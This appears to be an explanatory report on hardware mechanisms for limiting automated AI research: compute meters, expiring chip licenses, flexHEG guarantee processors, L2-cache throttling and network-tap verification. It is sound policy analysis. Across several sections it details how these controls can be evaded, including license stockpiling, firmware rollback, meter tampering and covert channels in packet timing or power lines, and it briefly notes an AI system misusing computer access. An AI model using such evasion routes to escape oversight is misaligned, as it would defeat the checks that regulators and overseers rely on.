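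However, the number of sets of weights is a poor measure of computation. A tiny model updated 100 times a second produces 6,000 sets in a minute, while a huge one may take several seconds per update. The method could also raise false alarms. A service that hosts thousands of customers' fine-tuned models would load many different weights without training any of them, and storing the same model in another number format would change its hash. The method would also miss agents that write research code using a model whose weights don't change.

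### A meter on a research cluster

A limit on single training runs would miss the 1,000 small experiments, but reliable meters would still record their total of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The verifier would only need to add up the final counts from the registered chips.

A total for a single model is much harder to define. Casper and colleagues would count all the computation a developer uses to produce the finished system, including abandoned runs and "teacher" models whose outputs train the final one. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of a stronger model that helped train it. They admit that basic research is hard to assign to any one model. For example, an agent might discover a training method that improves every later model. A company-wide total avoids this problem because it counts each experiment once, regardless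 of which models benefit.

In automated research, Petrie and Aarne's log could attribute almost a whole cluster's computation to one tiny model. If an agent reads the results of 1,000 experiments and then writes the code for another, the log would include the counts from all 1,000 in the new model's total. But if the results left the cluster and came back as a few pages of text, they might fit within the allowance for unexplained data, and the new model's count would be very small.

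Shavit's snapshots would miss most short experiments. At one snapshot every ten days, an hour-long experiment on one chip has a 0.4% chance of being captured. But together the snapshots are a random sample of what the chips were doing. Inspecting 300 chips after a month would yield about 900 snapshots. If 30% of them came from experiments, the verifier could estimate that experiments took up 30% of chip time, give or take about three percentage points. The margin would be wider if many of the inspected chips had worked on the same jobs.

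The paperwork would be heavy, because the developer needs a transcript for every run that an inspector might find, however small. Shavit therefore suggests exempting some chips used for small-scale research, but that exemption could cover much of the work that a limit on automated research is meant to restrict. Reinforcement learning also complicates one of Shavit's safeguards against false transcripts. The safeguard requires developers to commit to their training data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of that data during training.

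A limit in FLOP would also affect experiments far more than the agents that design them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. At Chan and colleagues' figure of 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens per researcher-day, one day of an agent's research would take about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, not counting the text it reads. One experiment of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would use as much of the allowance as a million such days. The agents' work would use a larger share of a limit in chip-hours, because chips run at low utilization when generating text.

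A meter cannot show what a company learned from its experiments. For example, Anthropic's $18,000 project on supervising stronger models would have used the same amount of computation even if every idea had failed.

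## Chip licenses that must be renewed

A meter can enforce a limit if the chip slows down or stops when the meter reaches a set count. In offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a signed license for a certain amount of use. The operator must get the next license from a licensor, such as a regulator, before the current one runs out. A license is a small file that can arrive by email or on a storage device, so the chip needs no internet connection.

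Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed such licenses in January 2024, mainly to enforce export controls. CNAS (2024) likened them to the license keys that unlock commercial software. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, designed a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by installing new firmware.

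The licenses expire because a command to switch off might never reach the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that nobody can reliably send one to a chip that is in an unknown place, has no internet connection, and may be shielded. If the chip needs fresh permission to keep running, the licensor can stop it just by withholding that permission.

### From request to expiry

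RAND's scheme, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, combines a license, a meter and a throttling action, which limits the chip once the license runs out. In Petrie's 2025 design, one cycle has five steps:

1. *Request.* The chip generates a nonce, and the operator sends it to the licensor.
2. *License.* If the licensor approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that nonce.
3. *Check.* The chip checks the signature with the licensor's public key and compares the nonce with its own. If both are right, it adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
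4. *Countdown.* The allowance falls as the chip works.
5. *Expiry.* When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another valid license.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an operator can't gain anything by restarting it.

In the 2024 firmware design, the licensor can issue numbered licenses in advance, each for one particular chip, without the chip having to request them. Each license in Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, that is just under seven days of continuous running. Petrie chose clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and because the aim is only to enable or disable a chip, whatever it is computing. At the performance assumed in the earlier examples, one such license for each of 100,000 chips would allow about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>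 FLOP, enough for some 235 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each.

A license for a fixed number of clock cycles does not expire on a set date. If an operator switches a chip off for a month, its unused licenses are still valid afterwards. Running the chip at half its clock speed makes a license last twice as long, although the chip does no more work in total. An expiry date would prevent both, but the chip would then need a clock that the operator cannot set back.

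A chip without a valid license can stop completely or slow down. Ansari reports that in RAND's scheme, an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1% of its performance. A slowdown is less disruptive than a complete stop for an operator who renews late, but it leaves a large cluster with a useful amount of computing power. At 1% performance, 100,000 chips do the work of 1,000, which could still complete ten experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each in 29 days.

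Such a license permits any workload. To restrict automated research with it, the licensor needs other evidence of what the chips have run. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licenses only after auditors have received evidence that the operator followed the rules. A licensor could also cap a company's total computing by issuing fewer cycles than its chips could run. But the company would choose what to cut, and might cut service to customers before research.

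### Copied, reused and forged licenses

An operator who wants to get around the scheme has several options that need no special equipment. Petrie's designs counter each of them with something the chip stores or generates:

| Attempt | Defense | What the chip needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a license | The chip checks the licensor's signature | The licensor's public key |
| Using one license on many chips | Each license names one chip | A permanent ID |
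| Using one license twice | License numbers must rise, or each license must match a fresh nonce | A counter that only goes up, or a random number generator |
| Loading altered firmware | Secure boot | The manufacturer's public key |
| Returning to firmware from before the scheme | Rollback protection | The lowest firmware version it may run |

The counter needs memory that an operator cannot reset. If the chip kept the number of its last license in ordinary flash memory, an operator could save the contents, use a license, and then restore the old contents to use the license again. Signing the record would not help, since the old record has a valid signature too. Petrie therefore suggests eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused eFuses. The nonce avoids this problem because the chip does not have to store a record of past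 licenses.

Rollback protection works only if someone raises the minimum version after the update. Otherwise the operator can reinstall the old firmware, which still carries a valid signature. Petrie proposes that the chip use remote attestation to prove that its minimum has been raised. A flaw in any later release leaves the chip vulnerable in the same way until the manufacturer fixes it and the operator raises the minimum again.

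An operator might also tamper with the meter. To make this harder, the chip could compare several of its internal clocks and discard the rest of its allowance if their readings don't match. Petrie still considers tampering difficult to prevent in general.

### How long a license should last

Suppose a licensor stops renewing licenses for a large group of chips that run all the time. If their licenses run out at evenly spread times, then

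average delay = (licenses in reserve + ½) × license length

The last chips stop after one full license length plus the whole reserve.

| License length | Average delay, no reserve | Longest delay, no reserve | Average delay, three in reserve | Licenses per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 3.5 days | 1,825 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 24.5 days | 261 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 105 days | 61 |
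| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 315 days | 20 |

Daily licenses give the fastest control, but any renewal can fail. If one renewal in 100,000 failed, a company with 100,000 chips would lose about one chip a day with daily licenses and one a month with monthly licenses. A large training run would have to pause each time, because its chips work in step.

A chip also runs out of memory for recording licenses sooner when the licenses are shorter. If each license burns one eFuse and a chip has 100 to spare, monthly licenses could continue for more than eight years, weekly ones for just under two years and daily ones for 100 days. For new chips, Petrie calculates that 2,000 bits of one-time memory would be enough for five years of daily licenses.

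Another of Petrie's designs avoids cryptography in case someone breaks it. The chip and the licensor share 10,000 secret bits. Each request names 50 of them, and a valid license must contain their values. About 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had seen them all would still have to guess about 25 bits for a new license. At one try per second, 2<sup>25</sup> guesses take about a year. Daily licenses would reveal nearly all the secret bits in the same five years, so this design suits monthly licenses.

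Longer licenses have a drawback for honest operators too. In the firmware design, a chip loses the rest of its current license when it powers off, so a repair or restart wastes more of a long license than of a short one. In the version with fresh requests, every chip in the building restarts after a power cut with an allowance of zero, whatever the license length, and needs a new license before it can work.

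A chip stops working when its license expires, whether the licensor refused to renew it or was only offline. Petrie therefore recommends licenses that last for days, long enough to restore communication or deliver the license files another way. But licenses that let a company work through a two-week outage also let it work for two weeks after a refusal. A licensor that wants to be able to stop chips within a day has to guarantee almost uninterrupted service.

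### Licenses held in reserve

Petrie would ideally let a chip store several licenses so that operators can avoid needless interruptions. But an operator who expects a refusal may build up a much larger reserve. Suppose a company collects weekly licenses for all of its 100,000 chips but leaves 20,000 of them switched off for half a year. After a refusal, those chips could run for another 26 weeks and complete more than 1,200 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, even though each license nominally lasts seven days.

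Petrie's remedy is to require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before the licensor issues more. This lets the licensor control the size of the reserve. The licensor must then rely on the chip's report, and current attestation reports might need an extra field for license use.

An operator can't stockpile license files, because each request has a fresh nonce and each file works for only one request. The operator could still build up a reserve by making several requests in a row, since every valid license adds to the chip's allowance. To prevent this, the licensor or the chip would have to cap the total. The reserve disappears when the chip loses power, so an operator can't keep one on chips that are switched off.

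### What current chips already have

Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has the most important parts of a licensing mechanism. It has secure boot, attestation and rollback protection. Petrie infers from the rollback protection that the chip has some memory that an operator cannot easily change, but it is unclear how much of that memory is free. The H100 can also count clock cycles.

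New firmware could add the missing parts, which are the license check and the link between the meter and a throttling action. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. These are rough estimates by an outsider without access to the chips' internal design. Petrie also thought the task simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognize a type of workload.

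However, only Nvidia can sign such firmware, so a regulator would need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. Chips already sold pose a further problem because their operators would have to install the update.

Firmware is also open to physical attack. If the license check happens in only one place, an attacker can target it by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment or altering its circuits. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block verifies its own licenses and performs a simple but necessary task, such as routing data left or right. If many blocks stop, the chip produces faulty results, so an attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the logic beside them.

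Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie aims to stop a billion-dollar covert project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and treats defending against a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious goal. The blocks can't be added to finished chips. In the 2024 paper, Petrie estimated that licensing built into new hardware was two to four years away, and older chips would remain in use for longer than that. A design error in the blocks could disable chips that have valid licenses.

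### Features that customers unlock by license

Companies already sell hardware whose functions depend on a license. Intel On Demand let buyers of some server processors pay to activate built-in circuits for specific workloads. Intel's documentation describes an attestation service for proving such a processor's license state and meter readings. A regulator would want proof of both from an AI chip, among other things.

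Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and was winding the program down. The shutdown is weak evidence against the technology, since a commercial program can end for many reasons, but it removes the closest working precedent among large processors.

Entrust sells security modules, devices that guard cryptographic keys, at several processing speeds. According to Entrust's *nShield Licensing*, a customer can later buy a license that makes the same module faster. This resembles RAND's throttling in reverse, because the license unlocks a speed the hardware could already reach.

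With both products, a customer who doesn't buy the upgrade still has a working device, and one who breaks the lock saves the price of the upgrade. Under offline licensing, an AI cluster operator whose licenses expired would lose nearly all use of equipment worth billions of dollars, and so would have a much stronger motive to break the lock. In a critical essay, struct (2024) compares the proposals to digital rights management, the technical locks that publishers put on films and games. The comparison fits in one important respect, since in both cases the attacker may be the person who has the device. But an AI operator would have to defeat the lock on thousands of chips, while a pirate needs to copy a film only once.

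### The dispute over the H20

Foreign distrust of such controls was already affecting Nvidia in 2025, though no licensing scheme was in force. That May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require security mechanisms, possibly including regular location checks, on advanced chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The same month, Representative Foster's *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025) called for time-limited chip licenses and international cooperation in issuing them.

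On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, referred to the American lawmakers' demands and cited US AI experts as saying that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The summons came about two weeks after the US government had allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control.

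The published designs support a weaker claim than the regulator's, that some Nvidia chips have parts the company could use to build a licensing system. They don't indicate that it has built one. A Chinese buyer could still reasonably worry that Nvidia might do so later, since it decides what firmware its chips will accept.

Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a broader rejection, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. His post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a kill switch would help hackers, create a single point of failure and damage trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence in its security. The post also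 rejects a comparison with remote wipe on phones, because the owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

Part of this argument concerns secret controls that act without the user's knowledge. That part does not apply to an openly announced license, because the operator knows the rules and can see how much allowance remains. Nvidia also objects to central controls that the owner cannot remove, and that objection does apply to licenses. The company points out that its GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where an unexpected stop could be dangerous. CNAS would mainly limit such mechanisms to the specialized data-center chips under export controls, which would exclude most of Nvidia's examples.

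US policy has since moved toward selling China better chips. In January 2026, the government began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's more advanced H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Applicants must certify, among other things, that the sales will not materially delay American orders. On-chip licenses would let the government withdraw its permission after delivery, and Chinese buyers would weigh that risk when choosing between Nvidia and a domestic supplier.

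In response to the worry about lost sales, O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable controls could enlarge the market, because a government that can locate chips and disable diverted ones may allow exports it would otherwise ban. This is persuasive for buyers who would otherwise get no chips, but those who can already get unrestricted chips only lose by accepting a license. A rule for AI research might avoid much of the loss in sales if it applied only to clusters in the United States, though foreign customers would still know that the firmware existed.

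### Stolen keys and refused renewals

Anyone who steals the licensor's private key can issue unlimited licenses. In Petrie's firmware design, the matching public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with an update. An operator with forged licenses would not install the update, although attestation would reveal the old version. In the security blocks, the public key is part of the circuit, which makes it hard to tamper with but impossible to replace after a theft. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and by requiring several parties to sign.

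Losing the key is as serious as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips could never receive another license. Backups in several places protect against this, but each backup is another copy to steal. An attack on the licensor's computers or network could also stop chips across a country, unless the chips had enough reserves to keep running until the attack ended. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is therefore correct for a scheme with one licensor and one key.

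Even if the licensing system worked as designed, a government could abuse it by refusing renewals to punish a company or to put pressure on another country in an unrelated dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and expects many states to find such concentrated power unacceptable. A law that listed the permitted grounds for refusal and gave operators a quick appeal to a court might reassure a domestic company. A foreign government would have little reason to rely on another country's courts, so it would probably want a share in the decision.

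### Several licensors who must agree

A chip can require more than one signature on each license. Petrie mentions requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. If *k* of *n* licensors must sign, a thief needs *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 licensors can block a renewal by refusing or by being offline. The last column below assumes that each licensor is available 99% of the time and that their outages are independent.

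| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge a license | Licensors needed to block one | Renewal available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| One of three | 1 | 3 | 99.9999% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 99.97% |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | 97% |
| Four of six | 4 | 3 | 99.998% |

Requiring every licensor to sign gives the best protection against stolen keys but the worst against outages and political abuse, because any one licensor can stop all the chips. If only some must sign, no single government can shut down another's chips, but none can stop a dangerous project alone either, because the chip cannot distinguish a justified refusal from an abusive one.

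If an agreement between the United States and China required both governments to sign every chip license, either could halt the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each could license its own chips without the other's consent. Requiring two signatures out of three would avoid both outcomes, but the third licensor would decide every dispute between the two governments, and they would have to find one they both trusted.

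A related idea is to require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically. Ansari rates it as speculative and notes that no prototype exists. Open questions include who chooses the signatories and what happens when one fails to respond. With expiring licenses, failing to respond has the same effect as refusing, because the license lapses either way. The parties could agree on a short automatic extension, but this would lengthen the delay when they do want the chips to stop.

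Shared licensing also does little good if one company can sign firmware that skips the license check. Petrie and Aarne want future hardware to accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have approved it. Until then, governments that shared the licensing keys for Nvidia's chips would still have to trust Nvidia not to sign such an update and the US government not to order it to.

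## Chips designed to enforce rules on clusters

A license controls whether a chip can run, regardless of what it computes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would instead check each job against a set of rules and block only the jobs that break them. David Dalrymple, who developed the concept, originally imagined chips that enforce internationally agreed rules on their own, without reporting their location or computations to anyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, considers this unrealistic for early versions. A chip can't observe its user's intentions, and nobody could justifiably trust new security hardware without occasional inspections, for which inspectors would need a register of owners and locations.

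### The processor, the interlock and the enclosure

The design adds three things to an AI chip. The first is the guarantee processor, which can enforce rules as well as count operations. It would be small and have a published design, so that rival governments could examine it. Petrie and Aarne want it to be fast enough to spot-check results by repeating the work of one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

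The second is the interlock, a component that all data and instructions for the AI chip must pass through. This lets the guarantee processor monitor the traffic and cut it off. The interlock doesn't depend on the AI chip's internal design, so engineers could adapt it to another company's chips.

For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne favor building the interlock into the network card, which other manufacturers can replace. But a network card handles traffic between servers or racks, and the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia NVL72 rack exchange data through separate switches. A small experiment could therefore run inside one rack without its internal traffic reaching the card. The card could also read the chips' memory, though a skilled attacker might falsify those readings.

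The third is a sealed enclosure around the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If the chip only reports on its use, the enclosure may only need to show signs of tampering for inspectors to find later. If the chip blocks jobs, the enclosure needs to respond to tampering when it happens, because later inspections won't deter an operator who is willing to break the rules openly.

In one design, sensors measure the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in the enclosure's walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its resistance. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. When they detect a breach, the system erases the chip's secret keys and can also destroy the chip. To destroy it, Petrie and Aarne suggest a burst of high voltage from capacitors, thousands or millions of tiny connections that close permanently, or a reactive material that burns through the circuits. They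 consider capacitors a good option for adding to existing chips.

A false alarm could therefore destroy an honest operator's chip. The enclosure must also release up to 1,200 watts of heat, and it makes repairs harder. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per chip. That cost matters because a hidden research program would have to open many enclosures.

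### One job from declaration to refusal

Suppose a rule forbids training any model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A company submits a training job for 10,000 chips and 20 days, which comes to about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the performance assumed in the earlier examples. In a version of Petrie and Aarne's design, the job would go through five stages:

1. *Declaration.* The company lists the chips that will exchange data and describes the planned operations, such as matrix multiplications and transfers between chips.
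2. *Rule check.* The guarantee processors compare the plan with the rules. They would block a 60-day version of the job at this stage, because it would use about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.
3. *Encrypted cluster formation.* Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the chips it will send data to, either from a stored list or from an outside authority that can say no. It generates a random session key, encrypts it with those public keys and sends it to the approved chips. Other chips can't read the data that follows.
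4. *Spot checks.* While the job runs, the guarantee processors recompute randomly chosen parts of the results and compare them with the chips' output. They also keep the running FLOP count.
5. *Permission or refusal.* The interlocks pass data for as long as the job matches its plan and stays under the limit. If the company kept the job running past day 20, the count would reach 10<sup>25</sup> on day 29 and the interlocks would stop the traffic.

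Some jobs can't be fully described in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the data determine which parts of the network process each token. For these jobs, the guarantee processors would have to record operations as they happen. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would generate about 10 kilobytes of records per second, or 1 gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. No single device could store the whole record for long, so the processors would have to summarize it as they go. Petrie and Aarne consider automatic checking of such records the most significant breakthrough still to be made.

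Even if all of this worked, the rule in the example would stop only the large training run, not small experiments or research agents. Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that, under a cap on training inputs, a state with more chips could use them to run AI researchers, which would improve the algorithms and in turn the AI researchers.

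*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes checking for many similar training runs happening at once, since a developer might be assembling a large system from small models. This safeguard could work against the regulator, because a cluster doing automated research would show the same pattern every day even if its developer were hiding nothing.

A rule based on approved programs would cover more of the research. The same paper suggests that authorities could sign popular models and common simulations as safe. Most chips could then run only signed work, and users would apply for a license for anything else, such as developing new models. If a regulator gave development licenses to 5,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, the company could complete about 50 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, instead of 1,000, in 29 days. The other 95,000 chips could still run research agents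 on an approved model, but the agents would have far fewer chips to test their ideas on.

### Limiting the size of a cluster

A much simpler rule limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, regardless of workload. RAND's 2024 paper on offline licensing calls this a "fixed set". Each chip would exchange data quickly only with the other members of its set, and encryption could keep other chips from joining. The rule also has to limit the bandwidth leaving each set, because otherwise an operator could connect many sets into one large cluster.

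If each set had 1,000 chips, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP inside one set would take almost eight years. Experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on 100 chips would be unaffected, since each set could run ten of them at once. The limit would hardly affect research agents as long as their model fits within a set, because they exchange mostly text and code.

Reinforcement learning depends more on the bandwidth limit. If one set of chips generates attempts and another trains the model, the new weights must be sent from the second set to the first. For a model with 100 billion weights of one byte each, sending them takes 100 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second and nearly three hours at 10 megabytes per second. The 10-megabyte limit would disrupt a system that updates its model every few minutes, unless the company kept both kinds of work within one set. It would also hinder training methods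 that rarely synchronize, though these already tolerate gaps of more than half an hour.

Much smaller sets would restrict experiments too. With ten chips per set, an experiment of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would take 290 days instead of 29. But such a limit might also prevent a company from serving its largest models to customers. (Governments could achieve a similar effect on existing racks by removing network links.)

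### Slowing language models and sparing other work

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose circuits that slow language models without stopping the chip. They are mainly concerned about an AI system misusing its access to a computer, so they put the controls where software can't reach them. Most of the circuits act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. Language models reuse a lot of data from this cache when they read a prompt, and they often have to wait for data from it when they generate text.

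Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, running the matrix multiplications that dominate inference. The table gives the loss of speed when each resource is cut to one-eighth, or when the delay is eight times as long:

| Restriction | Reading a prompt | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% |
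| Fewer accesses to each core's shared memory | 63% | 17% |

Six other programs, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, generally slowed down far less. The exception was a physics simulation that also relies on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly every program. Each circuit needs at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible addition to a GPU. The slowest restriction took about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

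These circuits can slow research agents directly, which neither a training limit nor a fixed set does. However, they don't detect AI, let alone AI research. They only restrict a resource that language models need, so they would slow a customer service chatbot as much as an agent writing research code. Ma and colleagues leave the choice of when to switch the circuits on to other mechanisms. They also did not simulate training, but a smaller cache would probably slow it too, because its forward pass resembles prompt reading.

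An 80% slowdown also leaves 100,000 chips with the output of 20,000. The company could switch to a smaller model to regain speed. Ma and colleagues count this as a success because the smaller model is less capable, but it might still be good enough to run many experiments. They also argue that rewriting the software would recover little speed, since the programs they used already adapt to the hardware. But they didn't test programs written specifically for a throttled chip, and AI agents are good at speeding up code.

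### Cost and state of development

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that outside developers could build a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. Their plan uses a tamper-evident enclosure and leaves the self-destructing kind for a possible separate project. It divides the work into four parts:

| Part | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing network cards | 12–44 |
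| Recording and checking the chips' operations | About 24 |
| Automatic rule checks | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

In total, the work for basic rules would take roughly 40 to 80 person-years, which is a small project by chip industry standards. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could come within two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing servers. Otherwise it would take longer, because it would have to wait for new chips. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers planned for the second half of the decade.

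The one prototype they mention measures a chip's power draw, so it demonstrates monitoring, not enforcement. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues, citing Ansari's April 2026 review, still described hardware enforcement as largely a set of policy proposals. Their own circuits exist only in simulation. A fixed set of chips should be easier to build than a full flexHEG because it doesn't have to analyze the workload, but it still needs secure links between chips and tamper protection.

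### Who signs the rules

A rule fixed permanently in a chip would soon be out of date, because software keeps improving and developers will find loopholes. The guarantee processor therefore has to accept new rules, but only if they carry the right digital signatures.

Aarne and Petrie describe a simple arrangement in which a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update to the rules. The rules expire after a period such as three months, so owners have to install the current version to keep their chips working normally. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones. Because the rules expire, they would also bind stolen and smuggled chips. But with a three-month lifetime, a new restriction could take three months to reach every chip after all the approvers have signed it.

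Control over updates gives more power than control over licenses, because an update can change what every chip may compute and who has to sign the next update. A government that held all the keys could stop a rival's research while exempting its own. Requiring every approver's signature prevents this, but then the approver least worried about AI determines how strict the rules can be. Dalrymple's original concept included permanent limits on what future rules could demand, such as a ban on making chips report to an authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers such limits probably infeasible in early versions, because someone would have to define them precisely in firmware that nobody could later correct.

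Another weakness of shared control is that one state could secretly free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign any change, leaving the other states' chips restricted. Aarne and Petrie, two of the main proponents of automatic enforcement, think that even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to many key states. They expect an agreement based on verification alone to be more stable in most cases, because a state that detects cheating can respond at once without first unlocking its own chips.

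One less drastic option is for owners to bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period, on condition that their rivals do the same. Another is for two blocs to each supply a guarantee processor, with the chip working only when both processors agree. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but a hidden flaw in either processor could shut the chip down.

Chips could also keep some basic permissions permanently, even after their rules expire, so that no government could switch them off completely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing small clusters with slow outside connections, on the grounds that they can't do anything very dangerous. Automated research weakens that assumption. Even if the guaranteed size were only ten chips, a company with 100,000 chips could split them into 10,000 clusters, run a project as large as Anthropic's $18,000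 one on each, and finish them all in about 38 days.

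## Checking workloads without trusting the chips

Attestation, licenses and guarantee processors all require the verifier to trust some part of the chip or its enclosure. Rival governments may never agree on a part that both can trust, and the newer designs would take years to reach data centers. Other methods work even if the operator controls every chip. In these, the verifier records or limits the data traveling through the cables, using equipment that engineers can add to existing buildings.

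Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a complete system of this kind for an agreement between hostile states. The working draft is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the AI hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. Nobody has built the whole system, but some of its parts are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store stock exchange traffic.

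### One record from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya divides an inference cluster into pods of up to a few hundred AI chips, each able to serve a model without help from the others. A pod's only connection to the outside is a monitored link. Suppose a research agent asks the model in one pod to fix a bug in some training code:

1. *Capture.* A network tap copies everything on the link, including the request, the model's reply, file transfers and administrators' commands. It hashes the data in groups of packets, without interpreting them.
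2. *Storage.* The operator and the verifier both receive the hashes. Only the operator has the data, and it keeps a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
3. *Challenge.* Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must deliver the matching data to a sealed facility on the same site. If the data is missing or has a different hash, the operator has failed the check.
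4. *Replay.* Computers in the facility reassemble the packets and run the declared model on the same request. The result should match the recorded reply.
5. *Screening.* Software checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was an approved one.
6. *Verdict.* Only a short answer in an agreed format leaves the facility. If there is no problem, it may contain nothing except the hashes that the verifier asked about.

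The operator has good reason to worry about a foreign device that reads all its traffic. In Cankaya's design, the tap's outgoing signal passes through an optical splitter, a joint of fused glass fibers that sends the same light down two cables. The operator gets the same signal as the verifier and can recompute the hashes to check that the tap sends nothing else. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

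The verifier has the opposite worry, that the operator will hide messages in ordinary traffic. A sender can encode a message in the packet-header numbers it is free to choose, or in the gaps between packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, describes a gateway that changes the packets' timing and replaces those numbers with random ones that both sides help generate. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway doesn't change the text of users' requests, so a message hidden there would still get in.

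An operator could also bypass the cables with radio signals or signals in the power lines. Cankaya thinks enclosures, filters and jamming could hold such leaks below kilobits per second, but not stop them completely. At 1 kilobit per second, leaking a model with 100 billion one-byte weights would take 25 years, but leaking a page of text describing a better training method would take less than half a minute.

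### How much undeclared work escapes

The sampling formula for chip inspections, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, also gives the chance of catching at least one false record. Here *p* is the share of records that are false and *n* is the number replayed. A replay takes far fewer resources than an inspection, so the verifier can check many more samples. The table shows the largest share of false records that would still have a 5% chance of escaping detection. The last column converts this share into a number of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP experiments run over 29 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips, assuming every record represents the same amount of computing.

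| Records replayed per month | Share of false records that could escape | Hidden experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | About 30 |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3 |

The required number of replays does not depend on the cluster's size. If the cluster produces 100 million records a month, 3,000 replays cover about one record in 33,000. When the verifier replays a fraction *r* of the records, an operator can falsify about 3/*r* records before the chance of detection reaches 95%. At one in 33,000, that is about 100,000 records.

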